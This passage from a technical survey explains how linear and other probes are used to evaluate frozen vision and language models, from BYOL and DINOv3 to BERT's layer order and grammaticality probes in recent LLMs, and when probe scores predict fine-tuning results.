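Here $F_{\text{frozen}}$ is the score with the pretrained network frozen, $F_{\text{random}}$ the random baseline, and $F_{\text{full}}$ the score after fine-tuning the whole network. A value near 1 means the frozen network scores nearly as well as the fine-tuned one. BYOL reached 77.7% on ImageNet after fine-tuning with all the labels, so its value would be (74.3 − 1.4) / (77.7 − 1.4), or about 0.96.

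However, the label "frozen" needs checking because parts of the model may still be trained. In the semantic-role study, the frozen condition keeps the transformer blocks fixed but trains the token embeddings, the starting vectors for each token. These can adapt to the new task, so some of the score may come from the new training.

### Features off the shelf

Reusing a frozen network spared computer vision researchers the time, computing power and many labelled images needed to train a large network for every new task. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) tested how well this worked. They took OverFeat, a publicly available network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and recorded 4,096 activations from one of its late layers for each image. They then used these vectors to train a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the linear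 boundary with the widest margin between the classes.

They chose tasks that moved gradually away from what OverFeat had learned to do. For each task, the table compares their result with that of the best method in their comparison that did not use a deep network. The results in the last column also use cropped and rotated copies of the training images and a simple rescaling of the activations.

| Task | Best method without a deep network | Linear classifier on OverFeat | With altered copies |
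|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects (mean average precision) | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene (accuracy, %) | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| 200 bird species (accuracy, %) | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| 102 kinds of flower (accuracy, %) | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |

The result for common objects was the least surprising, because ImageNet covers most of those objects. On the other three tasks, specialised systems, some of which had taken weeks to tune, beat the plain version but lost to the version with altered copies. Razavian and colleagues concluded that anyone proposing a new recognition method should compare it with a simple classifier trained on generic deep features.

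They also noted that adapting the features to each task would probably improve the results. For object detection, which requires finding objects as well as naming them, they cited another group's scores of 46.2 with off-the-shelf features and 53.1 after fine-tuning.

### The linear evaluation protocol

OverFeat was trained on labelled images, so researchers could judge it by how often it predicted the labels correctly. *Self-supervised* networks learn from unlabelled images, so they have no such score. BYOL, for example, makes two altered versions of a photograph by cropping it and changing its colours. It trains one network to predict, from one version, the vector that a second, slowly changing network computes from the other. The accuracy of this prediction is a poor measure of the network's quality, because the prediction would always be right if every image were given the same vector.

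Researchers therefore grade such networks by adding a linear classifier and measuring its accuracy, usually on ImageNet. Grill and colleagues set out this *linear evaluation protocol* in detail:

1. Freeze the network, including the running averages that some layers use to rescale their activations.
2. Prepare the images. For training, crop each one at random, resize it to 224 × 224 pixels and sometimes flip it. For testing, shrink the image until its shorter side is 256 pixels and take the central 224 × 224.
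3. Train a linear classifier on the network's vectors for 80 passes through the training images, with no penalty on large weights.
4. Repeat this with five learning rates, which set the size of the training steps. Choose the best one on 10,009 images held back from the training set, and report that classifier's accuracy on the test set.

BYOL's 74.3% was 1.3 points above the best earlier self-supervised result for the same network design, ResNet-50. Networks trained with labels reached 76.5%, or 78.9% with a better training method.

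Small departures from the protocol change the score. Grill and colleagues got better results from a linear classifier on the same frozen network by altering the training images more strongly and discouraging extreme outputs. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if they come from the same protocol.

Some departures from freezing the network are harmless. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, trains the classifier for 90 passes over the data and reports similar results when the classifier instead learns alongside the network during pretraining. The network is not frozen during joint training, but the program blocks the classifier's error signal from reaching it, so the labels still can't influence the vectors.

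The standard version is also a rather easy test of transfer, because only the task is new. BYOL is pretrained on the ImageNet training photographs, and the classifier then trains on the same photographs with all their labels. Zhai and colleagues object that using all the labels defeats one of the main purposes of pretraining, which is to make do with few labels.

### How DINOv3 is graded

Linear evaluation is still in use, but a single ImageNet score is no longer very informative about the strongest networks. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) present a self-supervised image network with 7 billion weights and test it frozen on many tasks. A linear classifier on the network's summary vector for each image reached 88.4% on ImageNet, up from 87.3% for its predecessor, DINOv2. Two networks trained on images with accompanying text, SigLIP 2 and PEcore, reached 89.1% and 89.3%.

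The order changed when the task required information about each part of an image. Siméoni and colleagues trained linear readouts on the vectors for small image patches to label the object or surface in each place and, separately, to estimate its distance from the camera. They scored labelling by the overlap between predicted and true regions, on a scale from 0 to 100. DINOv3 scored 55.9 on ADE20k, a collection of varied scenes, while SigLIP 2 scored 42.7 and PEcore 38.9. For distance in indoor scenes, the typical error was 0.309 for DINOv3, 0.494 for SigLIP 2 and 0.590 for PEcore. PEcore had the best ImageNet score of the three but the worst results on both of these tasks, so a linear probe measures how well a network's representation suits a particular task, and a network that scores well on one task may not score well on others.

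For video, Siméoni and colleagues used a larger readout, a small four-layer transformer. The networks' scores were closer together, which they attribute to the amount of training in the readout. A powerful readout can make up for weaknesses in the vectors, which is useful in an application but makes the networks harder to tell apart.

### Do probe scores predict the results of fine-tuning?

Someone choosing a network to fine-tune would like to compare the candidates with linear probes first, because probes take much less compute. This works only if probes rank networks in roughly the same order as fine-tuning does.

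Probe scores can predict scores after fine-tuning when the networks compared are versions of a single network. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* compares SimCLR networks trained for 50 to 3,200 passes through the data. Their scores with a linear classifier were almost linearly related to their scores after fine-tuning.

The relationship was much weaker when Zhai and colleagues compared 18 training methods on 19 tasks, including recognising pets, detecting cancer in microscope images and counting objects in simulated scenes. Each task had 1,000 labelled examples. A network pretrained with ImageNet labels averaged 65.6% after fine-tuning and 57.3% with a linear readout, while the same design trained from scratch averaged 42.1%. The frozen vectors were clearly useful, but fine-tuning got more out of the pretraining, even with so few examples.

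Some rankings reversed as well. One network was a discriminator, trained to distinguish real photographs from images produced by a generator. With a linear readout, it averaged 43.3% and beat two networks trained on puzzles about how the patches of an image fit together. After fine-tuning, both puzzle-trained networks did significantly better than the discriminator. Linear and fine-tuned scores were only weakly correlated on many of the medical, satellite and simulated datasets. Zhai and colleagues call linear evaluation a poor proxy for how well a network learns new tasks from few examples. They think some networks extract useful features that a flat boundary can't separate.

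He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, show how such a mismatch can arise. They hide 75% of the patches in each image. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the missing pixels. After pretraining, they discard the decoder and evaluate the encoder. When they increased the decoder from one block to eight, the encoder's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 65.5% to 73.5%, but its accuracy after fine-tuning rose only from 84.8% to 84.9%.

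With a shallow decoder, the encoder's last layers have to help reconstruct pixels, which makes their vectors less suitable for recognising objects. A deeper decoder takes over that work. Fine-tuning can retrain the encoder's last layers for recognition, so the decoder's depth then matters much less. Fine-tuned results also had less room to differ, since the same design trained from scratch on ImageNet's labels already reached 82.5%.

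Retraining one block of a network can change how methods rank. *Contrastive Masked Autoencoders are Stronger Vision Learners* (2022) compares its method with MoCo v3, which learns by comparing altered versions of images. MoCo v3 did better with a linear probe, but the new method led by 3.8 points when one block of each network was retrained.

In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) tested more systematically which easily computed score best predicts how models rank on other datasets. They scored 26 self-supervised models on ImageNet with a linear probe, a nearest-neighbour probe, and fine-tuning on 1%, 10% or all of the labels. Then they tested the models on eleven other datasets and compared the rankings, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly.

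Linear and nearest-neighbour probes ranked the models almost identically on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.99 once the vectors had been normalised. The linear probe was also the best predictor of performance on the new datasets on average, with a correlation of 0.85. But that average includes both probe and fine-tuning results, and probe scores agreed best with other probe scores. The best predictor of fine-tuning performance on new datasets was fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet's labels, which the researchers call "few-shot" although it uses more than 100,000 labelled images.

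Marks and colleagues suggest that the length of training may be one reason. The new datasets were smaller than ImageNet, so fine-tuning on them took fewer steps and was more like fine-tuning on part of ImageNet than on all of it. They also found that the gap between probe scores and fine-tuned scores depended more on the network's design (a transformer or an older convolutional network) than on the type of self-supervised training. A result for one design may therefore not hold for another, which complicates comparisons like the one with MoCo v3.

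Agreement between different probes also does not establish that their ranking of models would hold after fine-tuning. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models trained on genetic sequences, found such agreement but left the effect of fine-tuning open. Its linear and MLP probes ranked 11 models similarly on 12 of 13 tasks, and the MLP probes scored on average only 0.011 higher on a scale from −1 to 1.

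The closest match between probing and fine-tuning comes from an experiment that compares pieces of knowledge within one model. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, started with relations that language models already encode, such as which continent a place is in. They replaced each answer with an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. Then they fine-tuned all of a model's weights on some of the places, without explaining the rule, and tested the model on the others. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich.

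Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze trained linear probes to predict the original answers, here the continents, from the model's vectors for the places. They repeated the experiment with 70 relations and 11 models of 2 to 27 billion weights. Within each model, how well the new labels generalised for a relation had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with the probe's accuracy, but only 0.63 to 0.74 with how well the model could state the original facts.

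The models' mistakes followed a similar pattern. If a model gave Munich the label for Asia, the probe was more likely to have ranked Asia highly than the model's own original answers were. Mehri and Schütze take this as a sign that fine-tuning builds on the structure the probe detects. But their evidence is correlational, since they did not change that structure to see whether generalisation changed with it.

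The results may differ from those of the image studies because the fine-tuning data differed. The animal labels were arbitrary, so a model could label a new place correctly only by using information about places that it already encoded. ImageNet has a million labelled photographs, so a network can learn much of what it needs during fine-tuning, and the state of its last layer beforehand matters less.

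### Two uses of the same score

Researchers use probe accuracy both to measure how useful a representation is for a new task and to infer what the network learned in pretraining. The same score can be good evidence for one and poor evidence for the other.

For practical purposes, the relevant comparison is with other ways of doing the same task, and it makes no difference where the accuracy comes from. A hospital that wants to detect tumours can use a large readout, or fine-tune the network, if that finds more of them. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* notes that difficult tasks such as outlining tumours often require fine-tuning.

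When a probe is used to study the network, it matters where its accuracy comes from. The probe therefore has to be simple, and its score has to be compared with what it could achieve without the pretraining. In the tense experiment, the best translation encoder did only slightly better than averaged word vectors. Someone who only needs a tense classifier could use either, but the small difference is weak evidence that learning to translate taught the encoder much about tense beyond what the words alone reveal.

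Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, report a case where the two questions have different answers. They built models that answer questions about images by combining an image encoder with a language model. They pretrained the encoder for different lengths of time, with the longest run using up to about six times as much computation as the shortest. They then gave every encoder the same joint training with the language model, which also updated the encoder's weights.

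Longer pretraining raised the encoder's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 80.4% to 84.4%, so the encoder had become better at separating categories of objects. But the finished models answered questions best after the shortest pretraining, and models whose encoder had no pretraining did just as well. Anyone who had used the probe to choose an encoder would have pretrained it for longer without getting better answers. Brown and colleagues pretrained their encoders on the same images that they used in the joint training, so an encoder that had learned from additional images might still have helped.

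Mehri and Schütze found the opposite mismatch. Some relations that a language model could recall had low probe scores, and new labels based on them generalised poorly. They call such facts "inert", meaning that the model can state them but can't build on them in that task. The low probe scores correctly predicted that the facts would be of little use for the new task, but did not mean that the model had never learned them.

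## What has probing found in language models since 2015?

The first probing studies of language tested vectors for single words. In 2015, researchers usually made these vectors by training a small network on a large amount of text, for example to predict the words around a given word. Each word had one vector, the same in every sentence. Researchers judged the vectors by checking whether similar words had similar vectors, or whether adding the vectors to a larger system, such as a parser, improved it. Neither test showed much about what information the vectors contained.

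### Grammar and geography in word vectors

In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) used linear classifiers to compare six kinds of word vectors in up to seven languages, including Basque, German and Polish. From the vector alone, the classifier had to predict a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) and, where the language and data allowed, its gender, case, number and tense.

A classifier that sees only a word's fixed vector cannot label every case correctly. "Put", for instance, can be present or past tense, but its vector is the same in both. Köhn therefore estimated the highest possible score by giving each word its most common label. The better vectors scored close to this maximum on every task.

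Because the classifiers were linear, their accuracy also showed how the vectors were arranged. Köhn proved that a classifier with one linear score per class gives each class a single region without dents or separate islands. High accuracy therefore means that the nouns, for example, lie together in one such region. For one popular type of vector, the classifier correctly identified 94.4% of the parts of speech. An earlier study had sorted the same type of vector into 1,000 clusters and given each cluster a part of speech, which was correct for only 81% to 86% of words. Köhn suspects that the clustering lost information.

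Word vectors also encode facts about the world. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) used logistic regression to predict hundreds of facts about 260 countries from their vectors, which came from a network trained on news text. The facts were taken from an online database. They tested the regression on countries left out of its training. For yes-or-no facts, such as membership of the World Bank, its accuracy was 90%, compared with 86% for always giving the more common answer. For numerical facts, they measured how far each prediction moved a country from its true rank. The typical error was 22% of the list's length, compared with 35% for guessing the average.

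The failures help explain where the information comes from. The probe located countries on the map very well, with a typical error of 7%, and it predicted income per person better than it predicted the size of the whole economy. It did worse than guessing on the numeric codes that an international standard assigns to countries, roughly in alphabetical order. It predicted telephone calling codes well, and these follow geography. A network that learns from the words around "Luxembourg" can pick up that the country is rich, because wealth affects how people write about a country and its code number does not.

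### Why language became the main field

In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight extended probing from single words to a network that translates whole sentences. Earlier translation systems had explicit components for phrases and grammar, whereas networks like this one learned only from sentences paired with their translations. According to Belinkov, this led them to ask what syntactic information the network learns, and how much. They trained logistic regression on its internal states to predict, among other things, a sentence's tense and the sequence of its main phrases.

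Their question applies to nearly every language network. Linguists have detailed theories of what it takes to understand a sentence, but a network trained only on text is never given them. If a probe finds grammatical categories in the network's vectors, the network may have learned them from text alone. That finding would also be evidence in an old dispute about whether a system can learn grammar from statistics alone.

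Labels for text were also easy to get. Linguists had spent decades annotating text by hand, mainly to train parsers, and researchers could reuse those annotations for probes. Köhn chose grammatical properties partly because annotated data already existed in several languages. Where no annotations existed, an automatic parser could label as many sentences as researchers needed.

In the same year, two groups probed vectors for whole sentences. Adi and colleagues ran the tests that appeared earlier, and Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik used classifiers to test which parts of a sentence's meaning its vector preserved.

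### Ten tests for sentence vectors

Conneau and colleagues turned these early experiments into a standard set of ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences. The tense experiment described earlier is one of the ten. The probe receives only the sentence vector, whereas in two of Adi and colleagues' tasks the classifier also received a word vector, so its score depended on both.

They applied the tasks to three types of encoder. Two were recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word in both directions and update an internal state at each step. One used the last state as the sentence vector, and the other, BiLSTM-max, used the largest value at each position in the vector across all states. The third was a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words and then neighbouring groups of words.

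Each design learned one of seven tasks: translating English into French, German or Finnish, reproducing the input sentence, writing out its grammatical structure, generating the next sentence of a book, or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Conneau and colleagues also tested each design with random weights. All the encoders received ready-made word vectors as input, so even the random ones had some information about the words.

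The table shows the accuracy of MLP probes in percent. The untrained column is for BiLSTM-max with random weights, and the translation column is for BiLSTM-max after it learned to translate into German. A parse tree is a diagram of how the words of a sentence group into phrases, and those phrases into larger ones.

| What the probe predicts | Guessing | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Translation encoder | Estimated ceiling |
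|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence, in six ranges | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 79.9 | 100 |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 | 100 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 84.0 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 82.2 | 84.0 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 98.0 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.5 | 85.0 |
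| Whether the subject is singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Whether the object is singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.5 | 86.5 |
| Whether one noun or verb is out of place | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Whether two clauses have swapped places | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 76.2 | 85.0 |

When a task's labels come from the parser, the ceiling is the share of those labels that a linguist judged correct. Probes can exceed this ceiling, as in the tense experiment.

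Averaged word vectors did surprisingly well on some tasks. They reached 68.1% on identifying a sentence's sequence of main phrases, where guessing scores 5%. Conneau and colleagues suggest that certain kinds of words indicate the structure. For example, "How long before you leave us again?" contains a question word, and word vectors reflect such categories. Averaged vectors scored only 50.8% on detecting whether two words had been swapped, close to the 50% expected from guessing, because an average is the same in any order.

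The untrained encoder is a more serious problem for crediting training with what a probe finds. To test for an out-of-place word, Conneau and colleagues replaced a noun or verb with another, as in "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the original had "ploy". The probe scored 73.3% on the untrained encoder and 73.4% on the one that had learned to translate, so practically all of the ability came from the network's design, its input vectors and the probe. They could not explain how. In a preliminary comparison, the untrained encoder's mistakes were unlike people's. The probe called 83% of the sentences altered, while people accepted 62% as intact.

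Learning to translate did raise accuracy on other tasks, by 10 points on the sequence of main phrases and by about 5 to 8 points on whether subjects and objects were singular or plural. But accuracy on word content fell from 88.8% to 56.0%. The words might still be in the vector in a form that was hard for the probe to extract.

Conneau and colleagues then compared the probe scores of more than 40 kinds of sentence vector with their performance in applications like judging sentiment or recognising paraphrases. Word content was the only task whose scores correlated positively with results on every application, and scores for sentence length correlated negatively with most. Translation encoders did better on most of the grammatical tests, but the encoder trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did best in the applications. It also scored much higher on word content, at 87.3%.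 The researchers conclude that the applications may have required little more than knowing which words were in the sentence. If so, success in an application was poor evidence that an encoder represented grammar.

### Edge probing

Sentence vectors also make it hard to tell which words a piece of information comes from. If a probe detects that a subject is plural, the information may come from the subject or from other words. By 2018, the leading language networks produced a separate vector for each word in context, so researchers could probe particular words. Earlier studies, including the one by Shi and colleagues, had shown that the vectors of translation networks encode properties of single words, such as part of speech.

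In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) extended probing to relations between words. In their method, *edge probing*, the researcher marks one or two stretches of a sentence and the probe predicts a label for them. In "Mary pushed John", the marked parts might be "pushed" and "Mary", and the correct label would identify Mary as the one pushing. The probe receives only the vectors of the marked words, which it combines within each part and passes to a small MLP. If the label depends on the rest of the sentence, the probe can use that information only if the network has already put it into those vectors.

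This common format let the researchers reuse existing annotations for eight kinds of task, some of which had two versions. They tested four networks: CoVe, which was trained to translate; ELMo, a recurrent language model; GPT, OpenAI's first transformer language model; and BERT, Google's transformer, which was trained to predict hidden words and whether two sentences belonged together. As a baseline, they trained the same probe on each network's starting vectors, which contain no information about context.

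The table gives the results for the larger version of BERT, which has 24 layers. The score is F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech of a word | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Type of phrase, such as a noun or verb phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Type of name, such as a person or an organisation | 91.8 | 96.5 |
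| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing) | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Finer properties of a role, such as whether the doer was aware of the action | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Pronouns that grammar alone can't resolve | 53.0 | 61.4 |
| Relation between things, such as cause and effect | 56.2 | 82.4 |

Context generally helped more with grammar than with meaning. It raised scores by 18 points for types of phrase but only about 6 for the finer properties of roles. On the difficult pronouns, one network scored 61.4, with an uncertainty of about 6 points, and the others scored close to chance.

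The 26-point gain for relations between things seems to be an exception, but it may not reflect much understanding, because individual words can indicate the relation. For example, a sentence containing "caused" probably describes cause and effect. When Tenney and colleagues added an unordered list of the sentence's words to the baseline for ELMo, the baseline closed more than 70% of its gap to the full network.

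They also examined where the context in ELMo's vectors came from. A version with random weights above the starting vectors beat the baseline, which used the starting vectors alone, but learned weights accounted for over 70% of the total gain. Much of the useful context was nearby. A probe that combined each word's starting vector with those of two neighbours on each side closed 79% of the gap between the baseline and the full network. The full network's advantage was clearest over longer distances. On grammatical relations, it scored only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words, while the simpler versions got worse much faster.

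An edge probe contains an MLP, so the probe itself may have learned part of the task. Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that MLP probes can be accurate but have low selectivity, as Belinkov recounts.

### The order of layers in BERT

Before networks like BERT, many language programs worked as a pipeline. One component labelled parts of speech, the next built a parse tree, and later ones identified semantic roles and coreference. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used edge probing to test whether BERT's layers follow a similar order.

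They measured this in two ways. The first lets the probe choose. Its input for each word is a weighted sum of that word's vectors at all layers, and training sets the layer weights together with the rest of the probe:

$$h = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, the weights $s_\ell$ are positive and add up to 1, and $\gamma$ adjusts the overall scale. The average layer, $\sum \ell s_\ell$, shows where the probe gets most of its information. If the probe puts half its weight on layer 10 and half on layer 14, the average is 12.

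The second measure starts with a probe that has only the starting vectors, and then trains new probes that can use one more layer each time. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement in F1 from adding layer $\ell$, the "expected layer" is

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

Suppose F1 is 80 with the starting vectors, 86 with layer 1 and 90 with layer 2, and then stops rising. The improvements are 6 and 4, so the expected layer is (1 × 6 + 2 × 4) / 10 = 1.4.

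Both measures put five tasks in the same order, from earliest to latest layers: parts of speech, types of phrase, grammatical relations, semantic roles and coreference. The smaller, 12-layer version of BERT showed the same general pattern. But the two measures gave quite different depths for the tasks. The largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, while the probes put most of their weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think many examples are easy to guess from superficial clues in the early layers, and harder ones need the later layers.

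The order is therefore an average and depends partly on how many easy examples each task has. It also describes some kinds of information better than others. Grammatical information tended to be concentrated in a few layers, but the probes used nearly all layers about equally for relations between things and finer properties of roles.

The order in which BERT processes linguistic information can vary between sentences. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes for the early layers labelled "Toronto" as a place. After the probes had identified Toronto as the one being "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, here a sports team. A strict pipeline would have settled the type of name before the roles. Tenney and colleagues chose such examples from ambiguous sentences, so these examples show that the order can change, but not how often it does.

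### Recovering a parse tree from distances

In edge probing, the researcher marks the words and the probe only has to name the relation between them. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the vectors contain the sentence's whole dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is linked to "was" because the chef was out of food. "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links away in the tree.

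Their idea was that distances between vectors might match distances in the tree. The vectors have to encode much else besides grammar, so the *structural probe* first applies a matrix $B$ that can pick out and combine the relevant directions. The distance between words $i$ and $j$ is then

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Training adjusts $B$ to minimize how far each of these squared distances is from the number of links between the two words, averaged over all pairs of words in each sentence. The same $B$ has to work for every sentence.

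Squared distances suit trees well. Suppose $B$ puts "chef" at (0, 0), "was" at (1, 0) and "store" at (0, 1.73). The squared distance is 1 from "chef" to "was", about 3 from "chef" to "store" and about 4 from "was" to "store", which matches the number of links between each pair in the tree. By Pythagoras's theorem, squared lengths add up when the steps are at right angles, just as links add up along a path. Ordinary distances could match these numbers only if the three words were on a straight line, which would not work for a tree with branches. Hewitt and Manning also found that squared distances gave better results.

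A program turns the distances into a tree by connecting all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. It recovered 82.5% of the hand-annotated links in newspaper sentences from layer 15 of the larger BERT and 77.0% from the first layer of ELMo. Linking each word to the next one gave 48.9%. An untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's starting vectors gave 59.8%, so learning accounts for a large part of the result.

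Distances alone don't show which of two linked words depends on the other. To find the direction, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix so that the squared length of each transformed vector matched the word's depth in the tree. The word with the smallest depth should be the root, usually the main verb. This probe found the root in 90.1% of sentences for BERT and in 64.4% for the untrained layer.

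The trees also take up little of the space in BERT's vectors. Reducing the vectors from 1,024 dimensions to 64 or 128 was enough for the best results.

A structural probe tests a more specific claim than most MLP probes do. Hewitt and Manning expect that a deep network trained on the same vectors would recover more of the links, but that would be weaker evidence of how the vectors are arranged. The accompanying blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, applies the probe to four sentences that each have a singular subject, with progressively more plural nouns between it and the verb. The probe still put the subject and the verb close together, although it got other links wrong. That closeness might help a model choose the right form of the verb, but the experiment didn't test whether BERT uses these distances.

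### Grammatical or merely likely?

Two studies from 2026 probe more recent models to test whether they distinguish grammatical sentences from likely ones. Grammaticality and likelihood often differ. For example, "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people make this mistake often, so it may well be more likely than a long, correct sentence about an unusual event. Critics have argued that a language model can't have a notion of grammar separate from probability, because it learns to predict text, mistakes included.

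The usual test compares the probabilities that a model gives to two nearly identical sentences, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". BLiMP, a widely used collection, has 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs, and each set tests a different grammatical contrast. Judging whether a single sentence is grammatical is much harder, because its probability also depends on how common its words are and how plausible its meaning is. Comparing the two sentences in a pair removes many such influences.

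Wang and colleagues compared sentence probability with the probe they had trained on ordinary sentences and damaged copies. They used six models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with about 1 to 9 billion weights each. They chose models that had not been further trained as chatbots, because such training changes the probabilities. To compare sentences of different lengths fairly, they averaged the log probability over each sentence's tokens.

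On BLiMP's pairs, the probe scored the grammatical sentence higher 80% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 75% to 80% for probability. The difference was larger when all the sentences were ranked together, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.79 for the probe and 0.58 to 0.62 for probability. The probe also outperformed probability on two other English collections. The errors in these tests were much subtler than the inserted, missing and shuffled words in the probe's training data, so it cannot have succeeded just by recognising the kinds of errors it was trained on.

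In all six models, probability still did better than the probe on pairs that tested whether a word like "themselves" matches its noun, and on pairs in which part of a phrase is left out. The probe did clearly better on words like "ever", which are acceptable only in certain contexts, such as negative sentences.

Other tests suggest that the probe does more than recover probability. Its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with the models' probabilities, and adding probability to its input did not consistently improve its performance. The probe did worse than probability on pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which is desirable in a probe for grammar.

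Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion weights, none of which had chatbot training. They used the difference-of-means probe, which other researchers had already used to look for representations of truth, and took all vectors from each model's last layer. The training sentences came from linguistics papers and a textbook, and the test sentences came from BLiMP. They counted a probe as successful on a set of test sentences if it was significantly more accurate, and by at least 5 percentage points, than probes trained with shuffled labels.

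By this standard, the probe succeeded on 13.4% of the 67 sets for the smallest model and on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B, the best-performing model. Success did not require high accuracy. In a later experiment with five of the strongest models, English probes averaged only 66.6% accuracy.

The comparison with probability was also less favourable to the probe than in Wang and colleagues' study. When both methods were used to choose between the two sentences of a pair, the probe ranged from 13.4 points worse to 6.9 points better, and it tended to do better in larger models. Li and Kim say they deliberately used a very simple probe and did not look for the best layer. Wang and colleagues did choose the best layer, and they tested larger models than many of Li and Kim's. The two results are therefore compatible, and they show that the probe's lead over probability depends on the model and on how the researcher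 builds the probe.

Li and Kim also asked whether the models have one general representation of grammaticality or a separate one for each rule. They trained a probe on each of 40 BLiMP sets and tested it on all 40, so a probe trained on verb agreement was also tested on sentences with a misplaced "ever". In Llama-3.1-8B, 94.4% of these combinations of training and test set succeeded, compared with 7.8% in the smallest model. Leaving out combinations that tested the same kind of rule lowered the success rate by only 2.2 points on average. Accuracy was 6.6 points higher when both sets tested the same kind of rule, so part of what the probes learned was specific to that kind.

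The signal also appeared at the right place in the sentence. In "These dogs likes to jump", nothing is wrong until "likes". Probes on the error distinguished the grammatical and ungrammatical versions, while probes on the word just before it correctly found no difference.

To rule out probability as the explanation, Li and Kim trained probes on unusually improbable grammatical sentences and unusually probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that had learned to recognise probable sentences should then have failed on ordinary test sentences, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any of the 25 models. Grammaticality was less completely separated from other properties, such as truth and plausibility. Probes trained on grammar predicted these successfully in about 11% of combinations, compared with 56% when they were tested on a different grammatical contrast. Removing the direction that the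 other properties shared hardly affected the grammar probes, except in some small models.

In both studies, some probes trained on English also worked in other languages. On Gemma-2-9B, Wang and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.83 for Swedish and 0.65 for Russian, compared with 0.66 and 0.47 for probability. On the smallest Llama model, the probe was only slightly better than probability in several languages. In Llama models, Li and Kim's English probes worked almost as well in other languages as probes trained on those languages, but they did much worse in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Those two models' representations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in the other languages did differ detectably, but often along a different direction than in English.

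## Can any inner representation be probed?

Researchers can train a probe on any representation, because training requires only a table of numbers with one row per example and a label for each row. The arithmetic is the same whether the numbers come from a transformer, a recurrent network or a list of word vectors, and whether the network learned from text, photographs or board games. Interpreting a failed probe is much harder. The property may be missing, but the researcher may also have chosen the wrong labels, combined the vectors badly, or used a probe that is too simple for the way the network arranges the information.

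The only practical requirement is access to the model's activations. Anyone can record them from a model with public weights, such as Llama, and a company can record them from its own models. Someone who can only chat with a model through a website gets its text but not its activations, so they can't train a probe on them.

### From whole layers to single units

A probe's input is usually one layer's vector, but it can also be several layers at once, part of a layer, or vectors from more than one token. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022) compares many of these options. In one task, the probe predicted the type of the smallest phrase containing two given words. For "luxury" and "maker" in "the luxury auto maker", the correct answer is a noun phrase.

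The answer depends on both words. When the researchers joined the two words' vectors end to end, a linear probe on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, was right 84.4% of the time. It was right 66.5% of the time with only the left word's vector and 40.8% with only the right's. Averaging the two vectors gave significantly worse results than joining them. Averaging loses the order of the words and mixes each pair of activations into one number, which the probe can't separate again.

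These probes received the activations of all layers together, but probes on layer 4 or 5 alone did better on this task. In a second task, marking where phrases begin and end, Arps and colleagues trained probes on only some of the activations. Probes given 20% to 30% of the activations matched those given all of them, and it mattered little which ones the researchers picked. Information about phrases was therefore spread widely over the network, so a probe that failed on one small group of units would not have shown much about the rest.

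### Measuring a hand

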